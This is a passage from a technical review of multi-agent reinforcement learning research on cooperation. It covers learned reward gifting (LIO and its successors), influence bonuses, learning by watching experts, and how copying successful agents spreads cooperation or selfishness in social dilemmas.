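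A simplified Escape Room shows the calculation at work. Let agent 1 always go to the door, while agent 2 pulls the lever with probability p and otherwise stands still. Agent 1 then expects 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1 points. Suppose that a single parameter θ controls p through the usual S-shaped logistic curve, and that agent 1 gives g points for pulling. Agent 2's update moves θ by

β × p(1 − p) × (g − 1),

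so one extra point of gift moves θ further up by β × p(1 − p). Moving θ up by one unit would raise agent 1's expected reward at a rate of 11 × p(1 − p). If the update is small enough that p hardly changes, the benefit of the extra point to agent 1 is

11β × p²(1 − p)².

This is always positive, so agent 1 learns to raise its gift even while g is below 1 and agent 2 is learning to stand still.

The benefit also shrinks quickly if agent 2 rarely pulls the lever. It is more than 600 times smaller at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.5. A giver cannot learn to reward a behaviour that it almost never sees, so Yang and colleagues made the LIO agents in Escape Room keep choosing actions at random at least 10% of the time with two players and 30% with three.

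### Who pays for the gifts

The penalty for giving enters only the incentive function's objective, so the giver's policy never loses reward for a gift. Yang and colleagues argue that the policy should not be trained on this penalty because it does not control the gifts. Keeping the penalty out of the policy's reward also removes an obstacle faced by the zero-sum gifting agents, whose ordinary reward fell whenever they gave.

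The weight α is hard to set. Yang and colleagues report that the penalty for giving starts pushing gifts towards zero as soon as training begins, before the giver and the recipient have learned what gifts do. Giving stops altogether if α is too large, but if α is zero, nothing discourages gifts that serve no purpose.

The simplified Escape Room shows why the balance is hard to strike. With β = 0.0001, the learning rate that the LIO agents had in the real game, and p = 0.5, adding a point to the gift raises the giver's reward in the next episode by about 0.00007 points. The giver gives the extra point whenever the other agent pulls, so if gifts are deducted in full from its reward, it loses half a point on average. The benefit looks tiny because LIO counts the effect of only one update, although the effects of thousands of updates add up.

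In practice, training penalised LIO agents for far less than the full amount they gave away. In Cleanup, α was 0.0001, so giving away a point counted as a loss of a ten-thousandth of a point. In the prisoner's dilemma, giving carried no penalty. In Escape Room the penalty had full weight, but Yang and colleagues applied it through a separate optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes) with a learning rate one tenth as large.

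Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, object that LIO's gifts do not come out of the giver's own reward and therefore change the game being played. LIO agents resemble Lupu and Precup's budgeted givers, except that their budget never runs out. LIO's results therefore show what agents can learn when giving rewards doesn't reduce their own, which would not be the case for two companies' agents paying each other real money.

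### The prisoner's dilemma

Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma without memory. The payoffs are T = 0, R = −1, P = −2 and S = −3, so defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating, whatever the other agent does.

Suppose that agent 1 gives agent 2 a gift of g_C for cooperating and g_D for defecting. Each update changes agent 2's probability of cooperating by a positive multiple of

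g_C − g_D − 1.

Cooperation therefore becomes more likely once the gift for cooperating exceeds the gift for defecting by more than 1. Whatever agent 1 does, it scores 2 points more if agent 2 cooperates than if agent 2 defects (−1 instead of −3 when agent 1 cooperates, and 0 instead of −2 when agent 1 defects). Its gradient therefore raises g_C and lowers g_D at a constant rate. Agent 2 adjusts its gifts to agent 1 in the same way. Cooperation may decline at first, but the gap between the gifts eventually passes 1, and from then on both agents become steadily more likely to cooperate.

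The proof assumes exact gradients and lets agents give gifts of any size without losing reward themselves. A similar result would be harder to prove for a game with a map, because the incentive functions keep changing the game while the agents learn to play it. Yang and colleagues leave that analysis open.

In the experiment, the agents remembered the previous round, estimated their gradients from five-round episodes, and could give at most 3 points. Over 20 runs, pairs of LIO agents came close to a joint reward of −2 per round, the value of mutual cooperation. This matched the published results for an earlier method, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), in which an agent chooses its ordinary moves partly for their effect on the other agent's next update. Both agents need an incentive function to achieve this, because a LIO agent paired with an ordinary learner defected while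 rewarding its partner for cooperating.

### Results in Escape Room

Yang and colleagues ran Escape Room 20 times with two players and 20 times with three. In the three-player game, two agents have to pull the lever together, so the best possible total is 10 − 2 = 8. Groups of LIO agents came close to the best total in both games. They also reached the best total of 17 in a five-player game with three agents at the lever.

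Ordinary policy-gradient agents never cooperated. They stood still or rushed to the shut door, and their totals were negative. Agents that could give rewards as an ordinary action sometimes solved the game, as did LOLA agents with a giving action, but the outcomes varied greatly from run to run. Yang and colleagues tried fixed gifts of 1.1, 1.5 and 2 points, all large enough to make pulling worthwhile, so these agents had the means to solve the game. Their failures therefore support the claim that giving is hard to learn by ordinary reinforcement learning.

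As expected, agents that ended up at the lever had received gifts for pulling it and almost nothing for their other moves. Agents that ended up at the door eventually received almost nothing, because an agent at the lever gains nothing by rewarding them.

Yang and colleagues also tested the role of delay more directly, in a variant where only one agent could use the door and only that agent could give. They tried a slow learner that kept its giving policy fixed over many of its partner's episodes, then judged the policy by the average reward it earned afterwards. This improved the pair's total reward, but much more gradually than LIO did. They also tried a version of LIO that skipped the new episode and estimated the effect of gifts from the first episode. It earned less and gave more than necessary.

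Like the PPO agents in Harvest, ordinary agents did not cooperate here, so the experiment cannot show whether LIO speeds up cooperation. It does show that LIO is more reliable than a giving action. LIO also uses two episodes for each round of learning, one before the recipients' update and one after, and a fair count of training episodes should include both.

### Results in Cleanup

The Cleanup experiments used two agents on maps of 7 × 7 and 10 × 10 squares, with episodes of 50 steps. Yang and colleagues removed the tagging beam and made the agents face upwards at all times, so an agent had to walk to the river to clean it. Each agent could see the whole map.

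Over five runs, LIO agents collected considerably more apples than any other decentralised group. The other groups included actor-critic agents, which combine a policy with an estimate of future reward, with and without a giving action, and agents with Hughes and colleagues' aversion to inequality, here a penalty for being ahead of the others. LIO came close to a single central learner trained to maximise the joint reward. One LIO agent specialised in cleaning while the other picked nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. The actor-critic agents also learned to clean, but then competed for the apples.

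Yang and colleagues tested which behaviour the apple picker had learned to reward by pairing it with three scripted agents at several points in training. One cleaned properly, one fired the cleaning beam but missed the waste, and one only moved about in the river. At episodes 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000, the picker gave much more for successful cleaning than for missing. After 40,000 episodes it also rewarded misses, probably because its real partner by then missed too rarely for the picker to keep learning the difference. Yang and colleagues note that rewarding the wrong actions can also disrupt a partner's cooperation. This may explain why a LIO agent that had been cleaning consistently stopped for a while around episode 30,000 of training on the smaller map.

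Cleanup is weaker evidence for LIO than Escape Room, because the version used may have been too easy. *D3C* (2020), a paper on a rival method, points out that apples grew back quickly and that the agents could face in only one direction. In its rerun, an ordinary actor-critic method also reached a near-optimal total reward, contrary to what Yang and colleagues found. Kong and colleagues later tested LIO with four agents on an 8 × 8 map where an agent had to step onto the waste to remove it. LIO performed poorly there, as it did in their other three games.

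### What a giver needs to know

In its basic form, LIO gives every agent the exact policy parameters and gradients of every other agent. Competing developers would have little reason to share these. *D3C* notes that an agent also needs every other agent's incentive function and return, which makes the method hard to scale.

Yang and colleagues therefore tested a fully decentralised version. After each episode, an agent models each partner's policy by finding the parameters that make the partner's observed actions most likely. It then uses the model to simulate how the partner's policy will update, and adjusts its gifts accordingly. These agents also solved Escape Room with two and three players, but learned more slowly. The giver must still know what its partners observed, what rewards they received and that they learn by reinforcement learning.

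Simulating a partner's update is easiest when the partner uses a plain policy gradient, as in Escape Room. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) lists features of modern learners that make this much harder. For example, their optimisers adapt the step size for each parameter separately, and some learners replay old experience in random order. The paper directs this criticism at LOLA, whose performance dropped sharply once agents had to estimate each other's policies. Decentralised LIO depends on the same kind of estimate.

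LIO gives recipients no way to refuse a gift. Yang and colleagues suggest that a more capable agent might accept only some gifts, depending on how it judges the other agents' behaviour. Chelărescu also suggested letting agents reject incentives based on the giver's reputation. In 2024 Kong and colleagues still listed the effect of refusals as an open question for their own method.

### When only the scale of the rewards changes

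Multiplying every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by the same positive number leaves the players' choices the same but changes how large a gift is needed to offset the gain from defecting. In the game from the convergence proof, defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating. If all the payoffs were four times as large, it would earn 4 points more, and a gift capped at 3 points, as in the experiment, would be too small.

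Altmann and colleagues found this weakness while testing their own method, DRIVE. LIO agents cooperated often under the original payoffs, but cooperation broke down when the payoffs were scaled. Altmann and colleagues attribute this to the learned gifts, whose size depends on the absolute size of the rewards. Scaling did not affect ordinary agents in these experiments, because their learning algorithm normalised the returns.

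They also changed the rewards gradually during training, with 20 runs for each condition. Under one schedule, every reward grew to about five times its original size. Under the other three, rewards shrank, rose in steps, or rose and fell repeatedly. LIO held up under all four schedules in a four-player coin-collecting game, but its cooperation fell significantly in the prisoner's dilemma, the two-player coin game and a 12-player version of Harvest. A developer who changed the value of an apple halfway through training would probably have to retune the agents.

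### What the successors improved

Some methods simplify how agents set the size of a gift. In a method called MATE, agents exchange fixed tokens of reward through a two-way handshake, in which the recipient can respond to the sender. According to *MEDIATE* (2024), MATE outperformed both gifting and LIO on collective return and equality in several games. *MEDIATE* then derives the token's value from the agents' expected environment return, which avoids LIO's second model and the computation it requires.

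Kong and colleagues tie gifts to the giver's own reward. In their method, LASE, an agent gives away a share of what it earns and keeps the rest, so gifts are zero-sum. The share for each partner depends on how much better the partner's action was for the giver than the action the giver expected. With N agents, it is

w = (Q_actual − Q_expected) / ((N − 1) × (Q_best − Q_worst)).

Q_actual is the giver's estimated future reward given what the partner did. Q_expected is the average of this estimate over the actions the partner might have taken, weighted by how likely the giver thought each one was. Q_best and Q_worst are the estimates for the partner's most and least helpful actions. If w is negative, the giver gives the partner nothing.

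With two agents and two actions, the share simplifies to 1 − p when the partner cooperates, where p is the probability of cooperation the giver expected. The payoffs cancel out, so multiplying them all by ten leaves the share unchanged. LASE should therefore avoid LIO's problem with scale, at least in simple games. The share also shrinks to zero as cooperation becomes certain, which may be why two LASE agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma ended up cooperating about 93% of the time instead of always.

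A LASE agent uses its own observation to estimate what its partners can see, then predicts their actions from that estimate, so it does not need their parameters. Over five runs in each of four games, LASE groups earned clearly more than LIO groups. Some of the gap could be due to tuning, since LIO's cap on gifts has to be set by hand for each game. In Cleanup, one of the four games, one LASE agent did all the cleaning and earned nothing from the environment, but received more gifts than anyone else. LASE rewards helpful behaviour, but it drops LIO's central idea of calculating what the recipient will learn from the gift.

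Zhou and colleagues do away with gifts altogether. Their agents, called Reciprocators, reward and punish others through ordinary moves in the game. A Reciprocator keeps a running balance of how much its partner's actions have helped or harmed it, minus how much its own actions have helped or harmed the partner. At each step it receives an internal bonus of

(the balance so far) × (the effect of its current action on the partner's expected return).

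The bonus is positive when the Reciprocator helps a partner that has helped it, or harms one that has harmed it. The partner's algorithm then learns that helpful moves lead to more reward, even though no agent sends it reward directly. The Reciprocator needs to see the partner's actions and rewards, but not its learning rule.

In a prisoner's dilemma with LIO's payoffs, two Reciprocators averaged −1.06 each, close to the −1 of full cooperation, while two ordinary learners averaged −1.98. Zhou and colleagues also tested Reciprocators over eight runs of a game where each agent has its own colour of coin. Any coin is worth 1 point to the agent that picks it up, but an agent loses 2 points when the other takes its coin. Two Reciprocators soon learned to collect their own coins and averaged about 8 points per 32 steps, compared with a published figure of about 2 for LOLA agents that had to model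 each other. Experimenters still have to set the weight of the internal bonus relative to the environment reward by hand.

None of these methods solves the problem of looking only one update ahead. Yang and colleagues suggested calculating the effect of gifts through a whole series of the recipient's updates. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) explains that this is risky because small changes early in the series can grow with each update until the gradient becomes too large to use. The paper's method, DUOS, learns a rule for updating an agent's policy to steer its opponent, and measures success by the agent's return over a long sequence of matches. It estimates the gradient from sampled outcomes, without differentiating through the opponent's learning. DUOS does not involve gifts, but the same approach might let a giver count benefits that arrive many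 updates later.

*Large Legislative Models* (2024) describes MetaGrad, a 2022 method in which a central designer, rather than the agents themselves, sets incentives for all the agents. The agents play an episode and update, then play another, and the designer adjusts the incentives by tracing their effect through the agents' updates. This is the same calculation as LIO's, but with a single giver. MetaGrad doesn't depend on selfish agents to create the incentives, but it needs a designer that everyone accepts.

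Agents can also solve Escape Room without rewarding each other if they take each other's rewards into account. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained agents that see what others observe and do, but not their rewards. Each agent estimates the others' rewards from what it would have received in their place, and gives these estimates some weight in its own learning. In eight runs with five players, ordinary PPO agents never learned to pull the lever, while the best of the new agents reached the optimum of 17. The same kind of estimate might replace the reward information that decentralised LIO requires.

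In every group that escaped, the same agents pulled the lever in each episode and got nothing in return. Mohamed and colleagues then gave the agents a record of which agents had earned more in earlier episodes. This spread the burden more evenly, but the group's return fell to about a quarter of the optimum because the agents had no signal for whose turn it was.

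## Does watching or influencing other agents speed up cooperation?

Agents can also learn from each other without exchanging reward, either by learning which of their actions change what others do or by watching agents that are already good at the task. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) tested the first idea in Harvest and Cleanup by giving agents extra reward for influencing others. This counts as social learning because what the influencer learns depends on how others react to it.

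### A bonus for changing what others do

An agent k that gets the bonus learns from the reward

r_k = α e_k + β c_k,

where e_k is its environment reward, c_k is its influence, and α and β are weights set by the experimenters. To calculate c_k, the algorithm compares two distributions over what another agent j might do. The first takes k's actual action into account. The second averages over all the actions k could have taken, weighted by how likely k was to take each one. It therefore describes what j would do if it knew nothing about k's choice. The influence is the difference between the two, added up over the other agents:

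c_k = Σ_j D_KL[ p(a_j | a_k, s_j) ‖ p(a_j | s_j) ],

where a_j is j's action and s_j is what j observes. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution p is from another, q. It equals Σ p ln(p/q), which is zero when the two are the same.

Suppose that k is equally likely to walk towards the orchard in Cleanup or to stand still. Agent j is at the river and cannot see the orchard. It heads there with probability 90% if k walks and 30% if k stands still, which averages 60%. If k walks, its influence is

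0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23.

If k stands still, the same calculation gives about 0.18. If j headed for the orchard 60% of the time whatever k did, k's influence would be zero. Walking earns k a bonus worth about a seventh of an apple when α = 1 and β = 0.62, the weight that worked best in one version of Cleanup.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that the influence bonus ignores whether the influence benefits either agent. The numbers would be the same if j were fleeing from k's fining beam. The bonus also covers only j's action in the same step or the next one. An agent that cleans the river gets no bonus for the apples that others pick 50 steps later, so any effect on cooperation has to be indirect.

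### Three versions in Cleanup and Harvest

Jaques and colleagues trained groups of five agents with A3C, an actor-critic method, and gave the bonus in three ways.

In the basic version, only some agents could earn the bonus. They moved first, and the others could see what they did. The algorithm calculated their influence directly from the other agents' policies, which decentralised learners could not do.

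In the second version, each agent also sent a symbol to the others at every step. The bonus trained only the choice of symbol, while the agents learned how to move using only the environment reward.

In the third version, which was decentralised, each agent learned to predict the others' actions and used these predictions to estimate its influence on the agents it could see.

The table shows the collective return at the end of training, along with the earlier results for Hughes and colleagues' inequality-averse agents.

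| Group | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 89 | 485 |
| Basic influence | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated by each agent | 392 | 588 |
| Inequality aversion | 275 | 750 |

Each version also had a control group with the same extra information or abilities but no bonus. The influence groups did better than these controls too, so seeing or predicting others' actions does not explain the whole gain. But no single version was best in both games. The decentralised version more than quadrupled the return in Cleanup but raised it by only about a fifth in Harvest, where it did worse than inequality aversion.

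The evidence on speed is less direct. Jaques and colleagues report that agents with the message bonus learned faster, but they do not count the episodes needed to reach a fixed return, and agents without the bonus often failed to learn at all. In the basic version, the bonus could cause a slight delay because they phased it in over 20 million to 350 million steps.

For Harvest, Jaques and colleagues dropped every run in which an agent never learned to pick apples. Such a group has a high return because only four agents are left to overharvest, much as constant tagging preserved the apples in the 2017 study, so dropping these runs is reasonable. As a check, Jaques and colleagues also multiplied each group's return by its equality score, and the influence groups still scored higher.

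### Why influence might favour cooperation

Recordings of one successful Cleanup group suggest an answer. The group's single influencer moved only when it was going after an apple, while the other agents wandered about as they waited. An agent at the river could therefore tell from the influencer's movements whether apples had appeared where it couldn't see them.

The other agents learn from their own rewards, so they will keep responding to a signal only if doing so increases their reward. An influencer therefore has to be informative to keep its influence. Jaques and colleagues make this argument for messages, which a listener is free to ignore. In 100 training runs of each game, agents that were influenced by messages more often also received more reward from the environment. The correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This fits the argument, though more capable agents might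 be better both at using messages and at finding apples.

The argument is weaker for influence through actions. An agent cannot ignore a rival that blocks its path or takes the apple in front of it, and Jaques and colleagues accept that this kind of influence may be uncooperative. They also note that a speaker that sent false messages would lose its influence if the agents met repeatedly, but perhaps not if they met only once.

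Part of the gain in Cleanup may have come from rewarding the influenced agents. In the best setting of the basic version, they received a bonus too, which gave them a reason to respond to the influencer even when they learned nothing useful from its behaviour.

In a smaller experiment, the influence bonus led one agent to help another directly. One agent was shut in a box, and another could either open the box or eat apples, which never ran out. Ordinary agents learned never to open it. With the influence bonus, the free agent opened the box in 88% of episodes, usually within the first few steps. Opening the box was the obvious way to change what the other agent did, so influencing that agent also meant helping it. A harder test would also have let the free agent lock others in.

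### Later tests of the influence bonus

Other researchers have found much smaller gains. In *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Heemskerk (2020) tried to speed up learning in the same two games by combining influence with curiosity, a bonus for encountering things the agent cannot yet predict. With the PPO algorithm, Heemskerk found no conclusive evidence that such bonuses made a difference, but did not tune the hyperparameters.

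*Kindness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Alamiyan-Harandi, Hassanjani and Ramazi, 2023) compared its own method with influence. In Cleanup, with PPO, the influence groups earned 525 points, 12% more than the 471 earned by groups without a bonus. In Harvest, with A3C, the influence groups earned 476, 24% less than the 622 earned by groups without a bonus. The Harvest result is more troubling because the basic version had more than doubled the return with A3C. However, these groups had four agents instead of five.

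In *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023) ran the fairest comparison, with a separate hyperparameter search for every method. In Cleanup, groups of five agents with the influence bonus did only slightly better than ordinary PPO agents and about as well as agents with a plain curiosity bonus. Agents that took each other's rewards into account did better than all three. In Harvest, the influence bonus made little difference.

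The tie with curiosity suggests that the influence bonus may help mainly by making agents try more things, whether or not these affect other agents. But Xiang and colleagues trained for at most a million steps, to find out which methods learn from little experience, while Jaques and colleagues phased in the basic bonus over at least 20 million. Influence may still help in much longer training, but the 2023 result is evidence against a quick gain.

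LOLA agents, which try to shape how others learn, do not reliably speed up cooperation either. *Sociodynamics of Reinforcement Learning* (Bouteiller et al., 2026) simulated populations of 200,000 learners that met in random pairs. LOLA promoted cooperation in the stag hunt but delayed it in Hawk-Dove, a game in which each player can fight for a prize or yield, and both do worst if both fight.

### Learning from experts

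In Ndousse and colleagues' experiment, the agents received no bonus for affecting others, but they could watch experts. The task, Goal Cycle, has three identical-looking goals at random places on a 13 × 13 grid. An agent gets 1 point for the first goal it reaches and for each later goal it reaches in the correct order, but loses 1.5 points for a wrong one. The order changes between episodes, so even an expert has to find it by trial and error. Agents turn from red to blue as they collect points, so a novice can see whom to follow.

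Ordinary reinforcement learning learns little from such demonstrations when rewards are rare. If a novice sees an expert open a door but gets no reward in that episode, its policy-gradient update is zero, so it learns nothing from what it saw.

Ndousse and colleagues therefore trained the same network to predict the agent's next observation as well. The added loss is the average error of these predictions,

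J = (1/T) Σ_t |s_{t+1} − ŝ_{t+1}|,

where s_{t+1} is what the agent sees next, ŝ_{t+1} is its prediction and T is the number of steps. An expert's unexpected move produces a prediction error, and the network learns from that error even without a reward. To predict well, the network has to represent what other agents are likely to do, but nothing forces the novice to copy them.

The experiment had five runs per condition. PPO agents that trained among experts but without the prediction loss all stopped after the first goal, scoring a total of 1 point, as did agents that trained alone with the prediction loss. With both experts and the prediction loss, agents eventually outperformed the experts in most runs and failed to learn in the others.

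When there was no penalty for wrong goals, the novices learned to explore for themselves instead of relying on the experts. When the experts were less skilled, the novices still did better than agents trained alone, but they outperformed the experts in only one run in five.

The experts had learned the task without watching others, by training with a penalty that started low and rose in stages. The solo agents had no such preparation, so the experiment does not show that watching is faster than a well-planned course of solo training.

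However, the novices had learned something more general than the three-goal task. Ndousse and colleagues put them, without further training, among new experts in three other environments. One had four goals, which allow six orders instead of two. The others were a set of four rooms and a maze, where walls hid a single goal. In all three, the novices outperformed agents trained alone and agents trained to imitate recorded expert behaviour. They also outperformed their original experts in the four-goal task and the maze. Adding two randomly moving agents to the maze did not cancel the advantage, though misleading demonstrators would be a harder test.

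The novices could also become too dependent on experts. After about 500,000 episodes, one agent was still improving with experts but getting worse alone. It had stopped exploring when it had no expert to follow. Ndousse and colleagues then switched it to 75% solo episodes and 25% with experts. It regained its solo skill and did better alone than agents that had always trained alone.

The method has not worked in every environment. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (Ye, Tao and Jaques, 2025) tested it in a game modelled on Minecraft, with 22 achievements such as making a pickaxe. A novice that could not see the experts averaged 15.44 achievements per episode. One that could see them averaged 14.44 without the prediction loss and 15.44 with it. These differences were within the margin of error.

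The experts averaged only 15.84, so there was little for a novice to learn from them. Another reason, Ye and colleagues suggest, is that agents in this large world rarely stayed within sight of each other. Rewarding them for staying close kept them together but lowered their scores. They did benefit from each other's crafting tables. More than 90% of the time an agent used one, another agent had built it.

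### When learning together is faster

Ndousse and colleagues' novices had experts to watch. *Learning Together, Better, Faster* (Barfuss, Tittel and Mann, 2026) examines the case where both agents are beginners. In its model, the world is in one of two hidden states, and an agent gains 1 point for guessing the state correctly and loses 1 for guessing wrong. Each agent sees a noisy signal. In the two-agent version, one agent guesses first and the other sees that guess before making its own.

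Pairs earned up to 14% more than single agents. When both states were equally likely, the second agent typically learned, without being programmed to do so, to copy the first if its own signal was weak and pointed the other way.

Whether pairs also learned faster depended on whether the agents had a reliable internal model of the environment, which let them calculate the expected reward of each action. Away from the points where the best strategy changes, pairs with a model learned about twice as fast as a single agent with one. Pairs without a model learned about half as fast as a single agent without one.

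This follows from the update rule, which multiplies each action's probability by exp(αF), where α is the learning rate, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. For an agent with a model, F is the action's expected reward. For an agent without one, F is the expected reward multiplied by how often the agent sees a given signal and how often it then takes that action. An agent in a pair acts in only half the steps and goes first in a quarter of them, so it meets each situation less often.

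Take α = 0.25 and an action with an expected reward of 0.5, which the agent chooses half the time after a signal that appears in 20% of steps. In a pair, the agent sees this signal while going first in only 5% of steps. Barfuss and colleagues double the rewards in pairs because each agent gets paid only once every two steps. The exponent αF is then roughly:

| | Alone | Going first in a pair |
|---|---|---|
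| With a model | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Without a model | 0.0125 | 0.00625 |

The doubled reward accounts for the whole speed advantage in this example. Barfuss and colleagues justify the doubling by assuming that an agent loses no time while it waits for the other to act. This assumption is reasonable for someone reading restaurant reviews, but less so for an agent that has to stop picking apples to watch a neighbour. The model is also perfect from the start, so the result leaves out the time needed to learn it.

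Pairs without a model are faster than the comparison suggests. They took about as long as a single agent to reach most of the reward that a single agent eventually earns, and spent most of the remaining time on the extra reward that only pairs can get.

### Learning a skill and learning to cooperate

Of the experiments so far in this section, the influence studies in Harvest and Cleanup are the clearest tests of cooperation in a social dilemma. Goal Cycle and the guessing game are not dilemmas, because one agent's success takes nothing from another. Agents in the Minecraft-like game can compete for resources, but Ye and colleagues did not check whether it meets the conditions for a dilemma. Studies in these three environments can show that agents learn a skill sooner, or learn one they would otherwise miss, but in a social dilemma the skill that brings an agent the most reward may be selfish.

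Ndousse and colleagues' best novices outperformed the experts by waiting while an expert tried the goals and incurred the penalties, then following once the correct order was clear. They call this a non-cooperative strategy. It did no harm in their experiment because the experts explored anyway. In a group made up entirely of such novices, each would do better to wait, and none would find the order. Exploring would become a public good, like cleaning the river in Cleanup, and the group would stop exploring sooner if its agents learned to wait sooner.

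The same thing can happen in Cleanup itself. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), five copies of the same language model played a variant of Cleanup and wrote notes for themselves between trials. One agent recorded that it had eaten 44 apples, up from 12 in the previous trial, by harvesting while others cleaned. Another in the same group had seen three agents clearing waste and wrote, "Let them handle most cleaning while I harvest." Both had quickly learned to free-ride from experience with their neighbours.

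Watching can support cooperation if the observer responds to how cooperative others are. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) tested imitators, agents that match the cooperativeness of those around them. In Harvest, picking an apple with at least three others within two squares gets the top cooperativeness score, and picking a lone apple gets zero. An ordinary learner grouped with imitators has a reason to spare thin patches, because if it strips them, the imitators will do the same. Groups with imitators did better in both Harvest and Cleanup.

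This is observational learning in a real social dilemma, but the benefit comes from making selfishness less rewarding for the agent being watched, not from picking up a skill. Payoff-biased copying has no such effect built in, and in the Cleanup variant above it would have favoured the agent with 44 apples.

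## When does copying successful agents spread cooperation, and when selfishness?

Under the copying formula introduced earlier, an agent is more likely to adopt another's strategy the more the other earns, and δ sets how strongly the difference in their payoffs counts. With δ = 1 and a payoff gap of 2, the poorer agent copies the richer with probability 0.88, and the richer copies the poorer with probability 0.12. In *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco take the formula from statistical physics and treat δ as the intensity of selection. When δ is close to zero, agents copy almost at random, and strategies spread or vanish by luck. When δ is very large, an agent copies anyone who earns more and nobody who earns less.

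### Copying inside one group

Suppose each cooperator in a large group puts 2 points into a pot, which is then tripled and split equally among all members. Each member gains 4 points if everyone contributes and 0 if nobody does. A defector receives the same share as the cooperators in its group but keeps its 2 points, so it always finishes 2 points ahead of them.

Let p be the fraction of cooperators, and let every agent meet one random member per round. A cooperator meets a defector with probability 1 − p and then switches 88% of the time. A defector meets a cooperator with probability p and switches 12% of the time. The change in p per round is therefore

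−p(1 − p)(0.88 − 0.12) = −0.76 p(1 − p).

Cooperators earn less than defectors in any mixed group. The fraction of cooperators falls from 90% to 10% in about six rounds, and the average payoff falls from 3.6 to 0.4. Cooperation declines faster when agents are better at copying success. With δ = 0.1, they would barely respond to the payoff gap, and the same decline would take about 44 rounds.

Copying can spread defection even when cooperating is in each agent's own interest. Suppose only two agents share the pot. If both contribute, each ends up with 4 points. If only one contributes, it ends up with 1 and its partner with 3. Contributing is the better choice whatever the partner does, since it yields 4 instead of 3 or 1 instead of 0. But an agent that doesn't contribute still ends up 2 points ahead of a partner that does, and if the partner copies it, both get nothing.

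In *The Cooperation Ceiling*, Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) prove a general result of this kind for learning rules that respond only to what members of a population currently earn, which include the copying rule above. When defectors outearn the cooperators around them, there is an upper limit on how often agents using these rules cooperate. Agents can exceed this limit by comparing their payoff with what they would have earned by acting differently. Foster and colleagues demonstrate this in a public goods game where agents contribute different amounts. Ordinary reinforcement learners also judge actions by their own rewards, so adding payoff-biased copying could make them less cooperative.

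People who copy success also cooperate less. In *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior* (Van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing, 2015), 200 people could pay to see what others in their group had chosen or earned. A month later, 160 of them played 20 rounds of a social dilemma in new groups of five, sorted by the information they had preferred. In the first round, 35% of those who looked at success cooperated, as did 36% of those who looked only at choices, but over all 20 rounds the groups that looked at success cooperated significantly less. A simulation with simplified versions of the two learning styles reproduced the difference, which suggests that the learning style caused it.

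### Copying among neighbours on a network

The large-group calculation assumes that any two agents are equally likely to meet. Jack and Brockmann, who built an interactive version of the prisoner's dilemma on a grid, credit Nowak and May's *Evolutionary Games and Spatial Chaos* (1992) with showing that the outcome can change when agents interact only with their neighbours.

A later model, *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, combines such a grid with the copying rule used here. Each agent plays against its four neighbours and also against itself. A cooperator earns 1 from each cooperator it plays, a defector earns b from each, and nobody earns anything from a defector. An agent then picks one neighbour at random and may copy it. With b = 1.5, the payoffs depend on where an agent stands:

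- A lone defector among cooperators earns 4 × 1.5 = 6, while each of its neighbours earns 4.
- On a straight border between a block of cooperators and a block of defectors, a defector touches one cooperator and earns 1.5. A cooperator on the border earns 4.
- A defector in a notch, with cooperators on three sides, earns 4.5. The cooperators next to it earn at most 4.

A lone defector is therefore likely to attract copiers at first. But it then has those copiers as neighbours and earns nothing from them. Once the defectors form a block with a straight edge, the cooperators along that edge earn more than the defectors beside them. With δ = 1, a defector that compares itself with one of these cooperators switches to cooperation 92% of the time. Each cooperator gets an extra point from the game against itself, but cooperators on a straight border would still be ahead without it, by 3 to 1.5.

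The notch shows how fragile this is. EvoLudo, a collection of evolutionary game simulations, likewise describes clusters of cooperators that expand along straight borders but are open to invasion at corners and ragged edges. Hauert (2002) systematically compared grids with well-mixed populations in *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* and found that space promotes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma only for a small range of payoffs, though he considers that range important.

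Another objection is that people may not copy as the model requires. *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren and Zeng, 2024) cites a 2010 experiment in which people in fixed networks tended to change strategies at random instead of copying richer neighbours. Such changes break up the clusters. This objection doesn't apply to artificial agents, which can follow the rule exactly. But they still need a game where the benefits of cooperating stay nearby. Harvest doesn't meet this condition, because any agent can walk over and eat the apples that a cluster of restrained agents has spared.

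### Copying between groups

If cooperative groups are richer, an agent that can observe other groups may find that the most successful agents are cooperators. Boyd and Richerson, in *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (2002), showed that a norm that benefits the group can spread quickly this way. In their model, agents mostly copy members of their own group but occasionally copy an outsider.

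*Coordination and norms*, a teaching text from the Cultural Evolution Society, works through a version with two groups and two norms. The table shows what an agent earns from one interaction.

| | Partner follows the good norm | Partner follows the poor norm |
|---|---|---|
| Agent follows the good norm | 3 | 0.5 |
| Agent follows the poor norm | 2 | 1 |

This is a stag hunt, so each norm is the better choice once it is common enough. Followers of the good norm earn more points than others when they make up more than a third of the group. Each of them also gives its partner 1 point, whichever norm the partner follows, so this point doesn't affect which norm spreads inside a group. It does raise scores across the whole group, which matters when outsiders observe the group.

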